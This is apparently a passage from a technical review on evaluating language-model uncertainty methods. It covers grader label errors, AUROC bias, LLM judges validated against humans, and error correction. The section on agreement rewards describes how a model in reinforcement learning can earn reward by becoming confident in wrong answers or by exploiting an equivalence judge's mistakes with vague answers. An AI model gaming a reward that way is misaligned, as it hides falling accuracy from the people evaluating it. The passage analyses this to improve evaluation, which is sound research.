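Santilli and colleagues' inequality shows that when a grader is more likely to accept wrong answers with low uncertainty, the measured AUROC is higher than it would be if the grader's errors were independent of uncertainty. They conclude that the measured AUROC is therefore too high, but it may still be below the true value. For example, accepting the answer with a score of 4 gives 0.73, which is above the 0.70 for random errors but below the true 0.75. A weak dependence may offset only some of the shrinkage caused by random errors, and a stronger one is needed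 to inflate the result.

Even a weak dependence matters when comparing two scores, because the errors no longer affect both equally. For example, a second uncertainty score might give the confident wrong answer 8 instead of 1.5 and another wrong answer 2.5 instead of 6, but otherwise agree with the first.

| | True AUROC | AUROC if the grader accepts the confident wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| First score | 0.75 | 0.93 |
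| Second score | 0.81 | 0.60 |

The second score is better because it catches the mistake that the first one misses. But the grader misses that mistake too, so the test counts the second score's warning as a false alarm. This is a particular problem for methods meant to catch stable errors, such as comparing answers across models, because the grader may share those errors with the evaluated model.

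### Response length as a shared factor

Label errors can correlate with an uncertainty score even if no two models share a belief. Many evaluations have labelled answers with ROUGE-L, a version of word-overlap F1 that counts shared words only if they come in the same order. Like ordinary F1, it penalises long answers. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "The capital of France is Paris" scores only 0.29, below the common cut-off of 0.5 for a correct answer.

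The probability of the whole answer can serve as a measure of certainty. If each word has a probability of 0.9, "Paris" has a probability of 0.90 and the six-word sentence 0.53, so the sentence gets the higher uncertainty score. Both answers are right, but the sentence is also labeled "wrong", so the score appears to have detected an error.

Santilli and colleagues tested how much this matters with eight uncertainty methods, seven labelling methods, four question sets and four models of about 7 billion parameters. The ranking of the uncertainty methods changed with the labelling method. Scores that only counted the tokens or characters in an answer were competitive when the labels came from word overlap or embeddings, but came last when the labels came from model judges. The same bias probably explains some of the earlier success of methods that depend on length indirectly, such as the probability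 of the whole answer.

To find out which labels to trust, the researchers collected human judgements of 450 answers by Qwen 2.5 7B, with four annotators per answer. Two model-based methods agreed best with the annotators: Qwen 2.5 72B with the grading prompt that Farquhar and colleagues had used, and AlignScore, a small model trained to check whether two texts are consistent. ROUGE-L recall, which here required every word of the reference to appear in the answer, came next. Recall doesn't penalise length, but a model can pass by listing several wrong answers along with the right one.

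Most of the word-overlap and embedding methods did poorly, partly because the best cut-off varied between question sets and depended on how wordy the answers were. A badly chosen cut-off gave nearly every answer the same label.

This is good evidence for using a model as the grader instead of word overlap, but weaker evidence that the model's remaining errors are harmless. As in Chandak and colleagues' study, the annotators only compared answers with references, so their labels can't be used to detect a wrong reference. Overall agreement also doesn't show where the errors fall. A grader could agree with people on 97% of answers and still make most of its mistakes on confident wrong ones. Computing each score's AUROC with the human labels and again with the grader's labels would directly test whether the grader's errors affect the results.

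### How much the choice of grader can change

Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) independently analysed the same problem in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*. For labels that flip at random with probability $p$, they give the measured AUROC as $A(1-2p) + p$, where $A$ is the true AUROC. This agrees with the formula above when half of the answers are right, in which case flipping 5% of labels lowers an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.725. If nine in ten answers are right, the formula above, which is more general, gives 0.67.

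They also measured how much a researcher could improve a method's apparent performance just by choosing favourable labels. For each of 14 uncertainty methods, they counted how often it ranked in the top three across question sets, first using the average over several model judges and then using whichever labelling method suited it best.

| Uncertainty method | In the top three with the average of model judges | In the top three with the most favourable labels |
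|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability in the answer | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Perplexity (average token probability) | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Probability of the single most likely answer found | 37.5% | 68.8% |
| Length of the answer | 31.2% | 56.2% |
| Semantic entropy | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| Semantic entropy, corrected for length | 56.2% | 66.7% |

An uncertainty method that seldom reaches the top three can do so half the time with labels that favour it. A team can distort the literature this way without cheating, by trying a few common labelling methods and keeping the one that makes its results look most sensible.

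Answer length reached the top three in 31% of cases even with model judges, which is surprising because Santilli and colleagues found that it came last with labels from such judges. The two studies used different models and question sets, so length may sometimes predict errors, for instance if a model writes more when it doesn't know the answer. Some model judges may also have a length bias of their own.

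Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend computing the AUROC separately with several judges and prompts, then averaging the results. With one judge, the standard deviation of a method's measured AUROC could reach 0.04, or a 95% interval of about ±0.08. Averaging over four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than ten calls brought little further benefit.

An uncertainty of 0.04 is as large as many of the differences between methods that papers report. Error bars usually leave this uncertainty out because they cover only the choice of questions. For example, McCabe and colleagues ranked 11 methods by how well they detected wrong answers. With 95% confidence, kernel language entropy and the spectral count of meanings each ranked between first and third, and semantic entropy ranked between seventh and eleventh. But GPT-4o-mini supplied all the labels using one prompt, so the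 intervals don't show how the ranking would change with a different grader.

That labelling procedure had another possible source of dependence. GPT-4o-mini rated how consistent an answer was with each reference from 0 to 100, and the highest rating counted. Some biomedical questions had up to 15 references. If each comparison independently had a 2% chance of accepting a wrong answer, at least one of 15 comparisons would accept it 26% of the time. Questions with many acceptable answers probably also produce more varied samples. False acceptances would then be most common where entropy is high, which would make semantic entropy look worse than it is.

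Averaging AUROCs over judges makes the result more stable, but it doesn't undo the shrinkage towards 0.5. In the example with four wrong answers, if four graders each accept a different wrong answer, their AUROCs average 0.70. A majority vote among the graders would label every answer correctly and give the true value of 0.75. Combining the labels before computing the AUROC is therefore better at removing independent mistakes. If all four graders accept the confident wrong answer, both procedures give 0.93.

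Tasks with exact checks avoid the problem. Ielanskyi and colleagues used programming problems with tests and a writing task, COLLIE, in which a program checks whether a text meets the stated requirements. They also tested model judges on COLLIE. Only the largest judges, with a prompt adapted to the task, produced rankings of the uncertainty methods that correlated with the ranking from the exact checks. Two COLLIE texts can meet the same requirements and mean entirely different things, so comparing an answer with a reference is the wrong test for this task.

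Other tests need no correctness labels. One shuffles a growing share of the words in a passage and checks whether the uncertainty score rises. This test can't be circular in the way a model's labels can, but a method that responds well to damaged input may still be poor at finding wrong answers. Correcting for length, for example, helped on the shuffling test but hurt in almost every other setting.

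### One model in both roles

Santilli and colleagues warn that if the same model labels the answers and is part of the uncertainty method, its errors in the two roles are likely to correlate, which could inflate the method's AUROC. They add that such errors are relatively rare, which limits the inflation. They didn't measure the effect, since their tests of semantic entropy used an NLI model to group answers.

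A rough calculation shows when false acceptances are rare enough to leave the measured AUROC reliable. Suppose a model gives 700 right answers and 300 wrong ones, and the uncertainty score is high for 70 of the right answers and 200 of the wrong ones, and low for the rest. The table shows the measured AUROC when false acceptances are spread evenly over the wrong answers, and when they all fall on wrong answers with a low score.

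| Share of wrong answers accepted | Spread evenly | All with a low score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 5% | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.76 | 0.87 |

At 5%, even the worst case adds only 0.02, which is less than the variation Ielanskyi and colleagues found between judges. At 20% it adds 0.09, nearly the whole advantage Farquhar and colleagues reported for semantic entropy over naive entropy. Using the same model for the score and the labels is therefore probably tolerable for short factual questions with good references, where graders accept few wrong answers. It is much riskier when the grader has no reference or the material is hard. The most vulnerable method is asking the evaluated model whether its own answer is true, because if the same model also grades without a reference, the score and the label are nearly the same judgement.

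The effect would be easy to measure with two models, X and Y, each doing both jobs. There are four ways to assign them, with AUROCs $A_{XX}$, $A_{YY}$, $A_{XY}$ and $A_{YX}$, where the first letter is the model that groups the samples and the second is the grader. The quantity

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(A_{XX} + A_{YY}) - \tfrac{1}{2}(A_{XY} + A_{YX})$$

is the average gain from using one model twice. Each model appears once as the judge and once as the grader on both sides of the minus sign, so a model that is simply better at one of the jobs adds the same amount to both sides. A clearly positive result would show that the double use inflates AUROC. A result near zero would not rule out errors that X and Y share, because those raise all four values.

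### Labels as training data

Label errors can do more damage to detectors that learn from the labels, such as *probes* (small classifiers trained on a model's internal states). Santilli and colleagues trained one set of probes on labels from Qwen 2.5 72B and another on ROUGE-L labels. The probes were among the methods whose relative performance changed most when the test used a different labelling method.

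A probe learns to predict labels, including wrong ones if they follow a pattern. Suppose there are again 700 right answers and 300 wrong ones, and the grader always accepts one particular confusion, which accounts for 30 of the wrong answers. One probe reproduces the grader's labels exactly, and another detects every wrong answer.

| Probe | True AUROC | AUROC with the grader's labels |
|---|---|---|
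| Reproduces the grader's labels | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Detects every wrong answer | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The test scores the copy higher than the perfect detector. Only systematic errors in the labels, such as those from a false belief or a length bias, can cause this, because a probe can't learn to predict random ones.

Hoche and colleagues wanted to avoid this risk, so they had Qwen label the training answers for their operator and Llama label the test answers. They wrote that using separate graders removes any dependency between the two sets of labels "by construction", but they didn't test that claim. It holds for mistakes that only Qwen makes, but not for those that Llama shares. They also repeated the evaluation with each question labelled by a majority of its 20 sampled answers instead of by one separate answer, and their operator kept its advantage. That check changed which answers Llama graded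 but not the grader. It would have been more informative to also label the test answers with Qwen, since a larger advantage with Qwen's labels would suggest that the operator had learned some of Qwen's mistakes.

The way they selected training questions may also have concentrated grading errors. The operator learned from groups of three answers to the same question, two that Qwen had labelled right and one that it had labelled wrong. Of 3,160 questions with ten answers each, 1,720 had the necessary mix. A question that the model always answers correctly should not qualify, but it does if Qwen wrongly rejects one of the answers. If Qwen rejected 2% of right answers at random, 18% of the always-correct questions would qualify, and training on them would push apart answers that mean the same thing. A question that the model always gets wrong qualifies only if Qwen accepts at least two of the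 wrong answers. The gains on the test sets suggest that good examples outweighed bad ones, but the share of bad examples is likely to be higher than the grader's error rate.

Another approach is to train without correctness labels. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict whether a question's semantic entropy is high or low. The aim was to save money, since a trained probe needs one answer, or none, instead of ten samples. The probes identified high-entropy questions with an AUROC of roughly 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and dataset.

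The researchers then compared these probes with ordinary ones trained on correctness labels. Both found wrong answers about equally well on the datasets they were trained on. On new datasets, the entropy probes did better by an average of 2 to 11 points of AUROC, depending on the model and the length of the answers. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is a property of the model, whereas correctness labels depend on outside information and can be noisy. That noise may include the quirks of a grader or of a dataset's reference answers. If so, a probe that has learned those quirks loses its advantage when the dataset changes.

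Training a probe on entropy replaces the grader's mistakes with those of the judge that grouped the samples. If an NLI model separates short answers from long ones that mean the same thing, the probe learns to predict high uncertainty wherever answer length varies. It also learns to predict low uncertainty when the model consistently gives the same wrong answer, since the entropy is 0.

A probe that predicts entropy very well may still have learned something trivial. On one biomedical dataset, the probe for Llama 2 7B did well even when it used the model's early layers. Kossen and colleagues traced this to yes-or-no questions, whose answers have few possible meanings and so tend to have low entropy. The probe could succeed largely by recognising the type of question. A separate check, in which the researchers added a passage containing the answer to trivia questions, was more encouraging.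 The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates of uncertainty also fell, although it had never seen such passages in training.

### Agreement as a reward

A model can also learn directly from judgements of sameness. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, used them to compute the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model becomes more likely to produce outputs that received a high reward. Their method, EMPO, needs no reference answers. It samples several answers to a question, groups them by meaning, and rewards each answer with the share of samples in its group.

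Suppose six of ten samples mean "Paris" and four mean "Rome". Each "Paris" answer gets a reward of 0.6 and each "Rome" answer gets 0.4. The method subtracts the average reward (0.52) and divides by the standard deviation (about 0.10), which gives each "Paris" answer +0.82 and each "Rome" answer −1.22. Training then makes "Paris" more likely, but it would have made "Rome" more likely if six samples had meant "Rome".

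Training to increase agreement raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics benchmarks from 30.7% to 48.1%, and that of a general Qwen model of the same size on MMLU-Pro from 32.1% to 50.1%. Accuracy was scored against reference answers, so the gains are not a product of the increased agreement itself. Zhang and colleagues think the training taught the models to choose more consistently among ways of reasoning they already had, rather than to reason in new ways.

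They also recognised that a model could earn the reward by becoming confident in wrong answers, so they skipped questions with very high or very low entropy. The lower limit keeps training from reinforcing errors that are already consistent, but a question the model gets wrong six times in ten could still become one it gets wrong every time.

The equivalence judge adds another risk. Zhang and colleagues grouped mathematics answers with fixed text patterns, but they used a small language model to group answers to general questions. Whenever that model wrongly groups answers together, they can earn reward without agreeing. For example, if it matches a vague answer with everything, vague answers get the highest reward, and training makes them more common. In an evaluation, such a mistake occurs only as often as the evaluated model happens to trigger it, whereas reinforcement learning rewards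 the model for triggering it.

Agreement can rise while accuracy falls, even when the judgements of sameness are perfect. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, studied a similar reward, which every sample receives if its final answer matches the majority. Accuracy often improves early in training. Later the reward approaches its maximum while accuracy falls, and in extreme cases the model gives the same answer to every problem. Ding cites experiments by He and colleagues (2026) in which training on up to 128 problems was stable but training on 512 or more consistently went wrong.

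Ding explains the effect of the number of problems with a simplified model in which each problem has two possible answers. Some parameters affect only one problem, while others, such as a general preference for a certain answer, affect all of them. With $N$ problems, each problem gets only $1/N$ of the training, so the model takes longer to settle on separate answers. A shared preference collects training signal from every problem at once and grows at a rate that doesn't depend on $N$. With enough problems, it has time to take over before the separate answers become firm. The critical number is roughly

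$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln\big(F^*/F(a)\big)}$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the random fluctuation that starts the shared preference and $\lambda$ is how strongly the shared parameter affects each answer. $F(a)$ is the average push towards the majority answer at the model's initial confidence $a$, and $F^*$ is the largest value that this push can take. For three samples per problem, $F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$, where $p$ is the probability of the preferred answer. $F$ reaches its maximum of 0.096 at a probability of 79%.

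With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, a model that starts by giving its preferred answers 62% of the time collapses at about 900 problems. One that starts at 73% collapses at about 8,000, and above 79% the simplified model never collapses. Experiments with a small neural network supported the main idea, since removing the shared direction prevented the collapse and restoring it brought the collapse back. However, predictions made at the start of training underestimated how often collapse would happen.

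This kind of training also makes semantic entropy less useful as a warning of errors. EMPO lowers entropy on wrong answers as well as right ones, so a model that used to give varying wrong answers to a question can start giving the same one consistently. After a complete collapse, every question has an entropy of 0 and the AUROC is 0.5. Only a comparison with answers from outside the model would then show that its accuracy had fallen.

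## Checking the judge against people

People are the most direct outside check on a judge, but they sometimes disagree about whether two answers mean the same thing. When they do, no judge can agree with all of them, so it helps to know how often people disagree.

### How well people agree

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, measured this while studying how much a model's accuracy depends on the wording of the prompt. Three students marked whether answers matched the reference, for 600 answers from each of six datasets. The researchers then compared the majority of the students with their grader, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both columns give kappa. (With three raters, this is Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two people.)

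| Dataset | Among the students | Majority of the students and the grader |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (multiple choice) | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| OpenbookQA (multiple choice) | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| GPQA-Diamond (multiple choice) | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| MATH | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| All six | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The overall figure of 0.90 is inflated because half of the answers came from multiple-choice questions, where the students only had to see which option the model had picked. On NarrativeQA, where models answer questions about novels and film scripts in their own words, agreement among the students was only 0.69. The grader agreed with the students' majority judgment about as well as the students agreed with each other.

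On SimpleQA, the grader agreed with the majority much better than the students agreed among themselves, but this doesn't mean the grader is better than people. If each of three raters independently mislabels 5% of answers, any two agree on 90.5% of answers, but the majority is right on 99.3%. A majority vote removes most careless mistakes, so it is a better standard for a judge than one person's labels. Like a panel of judges, it doesn't remove mistakes that the raters share.

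The students also worked quickly, each marking 3,600 answers in about six hours, or one every six seconds. The graders in the answer-matching study by Chandak and colleagues needed more than a minute per answer. The students' speed is plausible because the 600 answers from each dataset came from only 50 questions, each asked with 12 different prompts, so many must have been near repeats. The figures therefore rest on less evidence than the number of answers suggests, and each dataset's answers came from only one model.

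People would still disagree on some judgments however carefully they worked, and the best evidence for this comes from research on entailment. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) traces the finding to older studies, including one by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski in 2019 and a 2020 dataset called ChaosNLI, which collected labels from many people for each pair of sentences and showed widespread disagreement. In a 2024 dataset, VariErr NLI, annotators explain their labels, which helps to separate mistakes from reasonable differences in interpretation. Researchers now commonly treat these differences as information about the text, and *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues for detecting the ambiguity behind them.

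Semantic entropy usually depends on entailment labels, and people can disagree about those labels. Suppose 60 out of 100 people label a pair "entailment" and 40 label it "neutral". A judge that returns "entailment" agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time, and no other label does better. If researchers keep only the majority label, they count the judge as fully right or fully wrong on a pair that has no settled answer.

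Staliūnaitė and Vlachos (2025), in *Uncertain (Mis)Takes at LeWiDi-2025*, used semantic entropy to predict such disagreement. A language model wrote explanations for each possible label, and the entropy of those explanations helped predict how acceptable annotators would find the label. Their system tied for first place in one part of a shared task. The result suggests that entropy can reflect real ambiguity in a text as well as gaps in a model's knowledge, although entropy was only one of the system's inputs.

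### Sameness depends on the purpose of the question

Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026), in *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, give an example in which two databases each have an entry called "The Fast and the Furious" with the same director, but one entry is for the 2001 film and the other is for the whole series. Someone merging the databases has to keep the entries separate. Either entry would be an acceptable answer to a question about what an actor is best known for, but the series would be a wrong answer to the question of which film came out in 2001.

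Sampled answers also have no single correct grouping. "Twice a day" and "every 12 hours" mean the same thing to someone counting tablets, but not to a doctor prescribing a drug whose doses need even spacing. Someone has to decide which differences matter for the question before a judge's grouping can be compared with a correct one.

A validation has to give people and the judge the same question and the same rule. Hua and colleagues told their students to mark ambiguous answers as wrong, which settles how to mark many borderline cases, though the answers remain ambiguous. If the judge's prompt had been more lenient, some of the disagreement between the students and the judge would have come from the difference in rules. Strict instructions can also make raters agree closely even if the rule doesn't suit the people who will use the score.

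### Three recent validations

Three recent benchmarks compared judges with people on tasks that mostly involve judging sameness of meaning. *SciEGQA* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) asks questions about scientific papers, and five language models vote on whether an answer matches the reference. *AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) asks questions about long records of what an AI agent did. Its grader, Qwen3-32B, compares each answer with a reference and also has to consider whether the answer is complete and relevant.

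*How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge to compare sampled answers with each other. A text-only model has to answer a question about a picture by querying a vision model. For each query, the program draws five replies from the vision model and picks one at random, and the judge counts how many of the five mean the same as that one. The text-only model receives this count as a measure of how consistent the vision model is.

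| Study | What the judge does | Sample | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Compares an answer with a reference | 200 answers | 92.0% | 0.80 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Compares an answer with a reference | 300 answers | 92.7% | 0.83 (from the published counts) |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Counts matching answers in a list of five | 100 lists | 66% exact, 91% within one point | 0.79 (weighted by the size of the difference) |

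These results are respectable, but the totals don't show how many errors were right answers rejected and how many were wrong answers accepted. Zhao and colleagues also report this breakdown. Their grader accepted 190 of 205 right answers ($s$ = 92.7%) and 7 of 95 wrong ones ($f$ = 7.4%). With so few wrong answers, the 95% interval for $f$ runs from about 4% to 14%.

In SciEGQA, the judge agreed with people on 184 of 200 sampled answers, with a kappa of 0.80. If most of those answers were right, the judge's false acceptance rate could be anywhere from 0 to about 25%, depending on how many of the 16 disagreements were false acceptances rather than false rejections.

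The grouping result is weaker than the others, partly because counting matches in a list of five is harder than giving one verdict. The average error was 0.49 points per list, on a scale from 1 to 5. Since 25 of the 100 lists were off by exactly one point, the nine lists with larger errors must have been off by about 2.7 points on average. Even a one-point error can matter, since one stray answer among five raises the discrete entropy from 0 to 0.50. The count, like the entropy, can also be right when the grouping is wrong.

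Two experts produced the human labels in that study by scoring each list independently and then discussing their differences until they agreed. The paper doesn't say how far apart they were at first, so it's impossible to tell how much of the 34% inexact agreement came from the judge and how much from lists that people would also group differently.

### Partial credit and wider quality

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of judges. Three trained raters scored how closely each of 1,994 answers matched a reference in meaning, using 0, 0.5 or 1. A score of 0.5 meant that the answer covered only part of what the question asked. The raters' average kappa with each other was 0.80. Of 54 models given the same task, 27 agreed with the raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other, or slightly more consistently. The highest kappa was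 0.81, for Mixtral-8x22B, an open model from 2024.

Han and colleagues also explain why correlation isn't enough. It only measures whether the two sets of scores rise and fall together, so a judge that always scored answers 0.3 points too low could have a correlation of 0.95 with people but a kappa of only 0.45.

Two of the highest-ranking judges, Mixtral-8x22B and Llama-3.1-70B, had written some of the answers. Their high rank is mildly reassuring, because often accepting their own mistakes should have lowered their kappas. But each kappa averages over answers from four models, so a judge could accept too many of its own wrong answers and still rank high by judging the rest accurately.

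*Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND study by Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), tested graders that scored open-ended responses against a rubric, a list of what makes a response good, rather than comparing them with a reference answer. Across five language models and four expert-graded benchmarks, giving the grader one complete rubric worked better than more elaborate methods, such as scoring each criterion separately. In several cases, this simpler method matched or beat non-expert human graders at less than a thousandth of the cost.

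That is useful evidence about grading quality, but without reference answers it has limited bearing on sameness of meaning. The study is more relevant here as a warning that labels from non-experts can't show how accurate a model is if the model agrees with experts better than the non-experts do.

### What overall agreement hides

Suppose two models each answer 70% of questions correctly, and a judge accepts 95% of each model's right answers. But the judge accepts 10% of the first model's wrong answers and 20% of the second's, because it makes more of the same mistakes as the second model.

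| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Judged accuracy | 69.5% | 72.5% |
| Agreement between judge and people | 93.5% | 90.5% |

A validation sample with equal numbers of answers from both models would show 92.0% agreement on average, the same as in SciEGQA, but the judge would still put one of two equally good models three points ahead. Such a difference is possible in Yu and colleagues' study, because models from the GPT, Claude and Qwen families are both judges and evaluated models. They don't break down the 200 answers by evaluated model, so they can't rule it out.

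Easy items make the problem worse, because a judge can then reach high agreement by accepting nearly everything. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026), eight models judged each other's answers to multiple-choice questions. Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts were correct for 84% of GPT-5.5's answers. A judge that accepted every answer would have scored 80.5%, because GPT-5.5 answered that share of the questions correctly.

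A high overall correlation between models' and people's scores can hide a weak correlation within one group of items, as the entity-alignment study by Ravideshik and Kejriwal shows. Three language models and two people scored pairs of database entries, and in some pairs both entries referred to the same thing. The rank correlation between the models' scores and the people's was 0.86 to 0.92 over all pairs and 0.78 to 0.87 on non-matching pairs, but only 0.23 to 0.41 on matching pairs.

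Most of an overall correlation like this can come from the difference between matching and non-matching pairs, which people scored an average of 9.8 and 1.9 out of 10, respectively. A judge that ranked every matching pair above every non-matching one, but otherwise scored at random, would have a rank correlation of 0.75 if there were no ties.

The low correlations for matching pairs don't prove that the judges scored them badly. As Ravideshik and Kejriwal point out, there were only 50 such pairs, and people gave nearly all of them the same high score. When one set of scores barely varies, even small differences produce a low correlation. It is safer to conclude that the overall correlation of 0.92 is very little evidence of how well the judges did within either group. Error rates on right and wrong answers would be more informative than either correlation.

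AMA-Bench did not validate its judge on answers from the model used in its main comparison. All 300 answers in the validation came from GPT-5.2, but in the main comparison of memory systems Qwen3-32B both wrote the answers and graded them. Zhao and colleagues recognised the risk and repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-mini writing the answers. They report that the order of the systems stayed the same, but their figures show this only for the winner. HippoRAG2, second of the six systems with Qwen3-32B, came fifth with GPT-5-mini, although that test used a different set of questions.

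Their own system came first every time, which is some evidence that it didn't win just because the same model filled both roles. If Qwen3-32B tends to accept its own mistakes, that might also have raised all the scores in the main comparison by similar amounts, since every system there used it. But nobody has measured how often Qwen3-32B accepts its own wrong answers, and the 7.4% figure for GPT-5.2 can't be used instead.

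### How many wrong answers a check needs

False acceptances can only occur on wrong answers, so the number of wrong answers matters more than the total size of the sample. To tell two false acceptance rates $f_A$ and $f_B$ apart, the number of wrong answers required from each model is roughly

$$n = \frac{\Big(1.96\sqrt{2\bar f(1-\bar f)} + 0.84\sqrt{f_A(1-f_A)+f_B(1-f_B)}\Big)^2}{(f_A-f_B)^2}$$

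where $\bar f$ is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% *power*). For rates of 4% and 8%, this comes to 0.94²/0.0016, or about 550 wrong answers per model.

If a model is right 70% of the time, people have to label about 1,800 randomly chosen answers to find 550 wrong ones. If it is right 90% of the time, they have to label about 5,500. The AMA-Bench validation has only 95 wrong answers, and even 95 from each of two models would give only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a difference between 4% and 8%.

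Larger differences take less work to detect, and about 200 wrong answers per model are enough to distinguish a false acceptance rate of 10% from one of 20%. The smallest difference worth detecting depends on the models' scores. For two models with about 70% accuracy, false acceptance rates of 4% and 8% produce a gap of about 1.2 points, which matters if their scores are close but not if they are ten points apart. At 90% accuracy, the gap is 0.4 points. The check therefore matters less as models improve, although it takes more work because wrong answers are rarer.

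### A design that can find shared errors

Drawing more answers from the groups where errors are likely can reduce the number that people need to check, but nobody knows where the errors are until people have looked. Researchers can use the verdicts of several judges as a guide. They also have to include answers that every judge accepted, because the errors the judges share are in that group and a study of disputed answers alone would miss them.

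Suppose three judges grade 1,000 answers from one model, and people label 100 answers from each of the following groups.

| Judges' verdicts | Answers | Labelled | Found wrong | Estimated wrong in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All accept | 800 | 100 | 4 | 32 |
| Judges disagree | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| All reject | 100 | 100 | 98 | 98 |

The model gets an estimated 180 questions wrong, and all three judges accept 32 of those answers, or 18%. No vote among the three judges could correct these errors. The last column is needed because the sample heavily overrepresents disputed and rejected answers, so pooling the labelled answers would suggest that 51% of the model's answers are wrong.

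The estimate of 32 is still very uncertain, because four errors in 100 are compatible with a rate of about 2% to 10%, or 13 to 79 errors in the whole group. Any extra labels should therefore go mostly to the answers that all the judges accept. Choi and colleagues found a similar effect when they grouped answers by the model's stated confidence. With 200 labels, the typical error in GPT-5.5's estimated accuracy was 4.6 points when each group got the same number of labels and 2.5 points when larger groups got more.

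Researchers testing an uncertainty score should also group the accepted answers by that score, because an ordinary sample may contain very few of the wrongly accepted, low-uncertainty answers that inflate AUROC. Santilli and colleagues, for instance, used their 450 annotated answers to compare labelling methods overall.

The next step is to calculate a separate false acceptance rate for each pair of judge and evaluated model. One high rate isn't enough to show that the judge and the evaluated model share an error, since that model's mistakes may be harder to spot. In an invented example, models A and B each give wrong answers, and both also act as judges.

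| | Accepts A's wrong answers | Accepts B's wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| A as judge | 12% | 5% |
| B as judge | 7% | 8% |

Judge A's acceptance rate is seven points higher for A's wrong answers than for B's, while judge B's is one point lower for A's than for B's, so the two gaps differ by eight points. If the effects of a judge's general leniency and the general plausibility of a model's mistakes add up, they can't explain this difference. That leaves a special tendency of each judge to accept its own mistakes. Researchers could reword the answers and repeat the test to separate two possible causes of this tendency, shared beliefs and self-preference.

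If the two judges' errors on the same answer were independent, this comparison would need twice as many wrong answers as a comparison of two rates. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the two comparisons need the same number, because both judges grade the same answers and part of the noise cancels out. Mistakes that both judges accept equally often don't affect the difference between the gaps but raise all four rates, so researchers should report the rates too.

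Raters should work without seeing the judge's verdict or the name of the evaluated model. Ravideshik and Kejriwal's entity-alignment study gives a reason for caution, because judges that were shown another system's decision were often poor at telling whether it was correct. When the researchers reversed the decision, the judge's score moved by more than two points out of ten in 53% to 99% of cases. Some movement is right, since the judge was rating that decision and a wrong one deserves a lower score. People can also defer to a verdict they've already seen, and hiding it takes little effort.

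It also helps if the raters don't know what the researchers hope to find. Hua and colleagues didn't tell the students who did the marking what their paper was about. Ravideshik and Kejriwal did the rating themselves, so they knew what they were testing, although they didn't see each other's scores.

Human raters also make mistakes. The two raters in that study gave high scores to 17% of the non-matching pairs, many of which the researchers had chosen because they looked like matches. This is a higher false acceptance rate than the AMA-Bench grader's, although the tasks are too different for a fair comparison. If the raters and the judge wrongly accept the same pairs, checking the judge against the raters counts its errors as correct verdicts.

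Raters need to be experts when recognising sameness takes expertise. A layperson may confuse the drugs hydralazine and hydroxyzine just as a weak judge would. The expert should also check the reference in the most consequential cases. Han and colleagues required raters to reach 80% accuracy on a pilot of 350 tasks before continuing, which is a sensible way to catch people who don't know the material or haven't understood the instructions.

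### Correcting a score with human labels

Once researchers know a judge's error rates, they can correct its scores. With $q$ for the judged accuracy (written $m$ earlier), the identity from the section on shared errors is $q = as + (1-a)f$. Solving it for the true accuracy $a$ gives

$$a = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It is valid only if the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose $q$ = 0.70 and $s$ = 0.95. If $f$ = 0.10, the true accuracy is 0.60/0.85, or 0.71. If $f$ = 0.20, it is 0.50/0.75, or 0.67. Two models with the same judged score can therefore differ by four points in true accuracy.

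The judge scored GPT-5.2 at 72.3% accuracy on AMA-Bench. Correcting for the error rates from the validation gives (0.723 − 0.074)/(0.927 − 0.074), or about 76%. The score goes up because the judge wrongly rejected more answers than it wrongly accepted.

The uncertainty of the corrected figure depends on three sample sizes: $M$ answers graded by the judge, $n_1$ right answers labelled by people and $n_0$ wrong answers labelled by people. Its variance is approximately

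$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat a) \approx \frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{M} + \frac{a^2 s(1-s)}{n_1} + \frac{(1-a)^2 f(1-f)}{n_0}\right]$$

Grading more answers with the judge shrinks only the first term. If the judge barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, $s-f$ is small and all three terms grow quickly. For the AMA-Bench example, the 95% interval is about 72% to 80%, assuming the score covers all 2,496 questions in the part of the benchmark built from real tasks.

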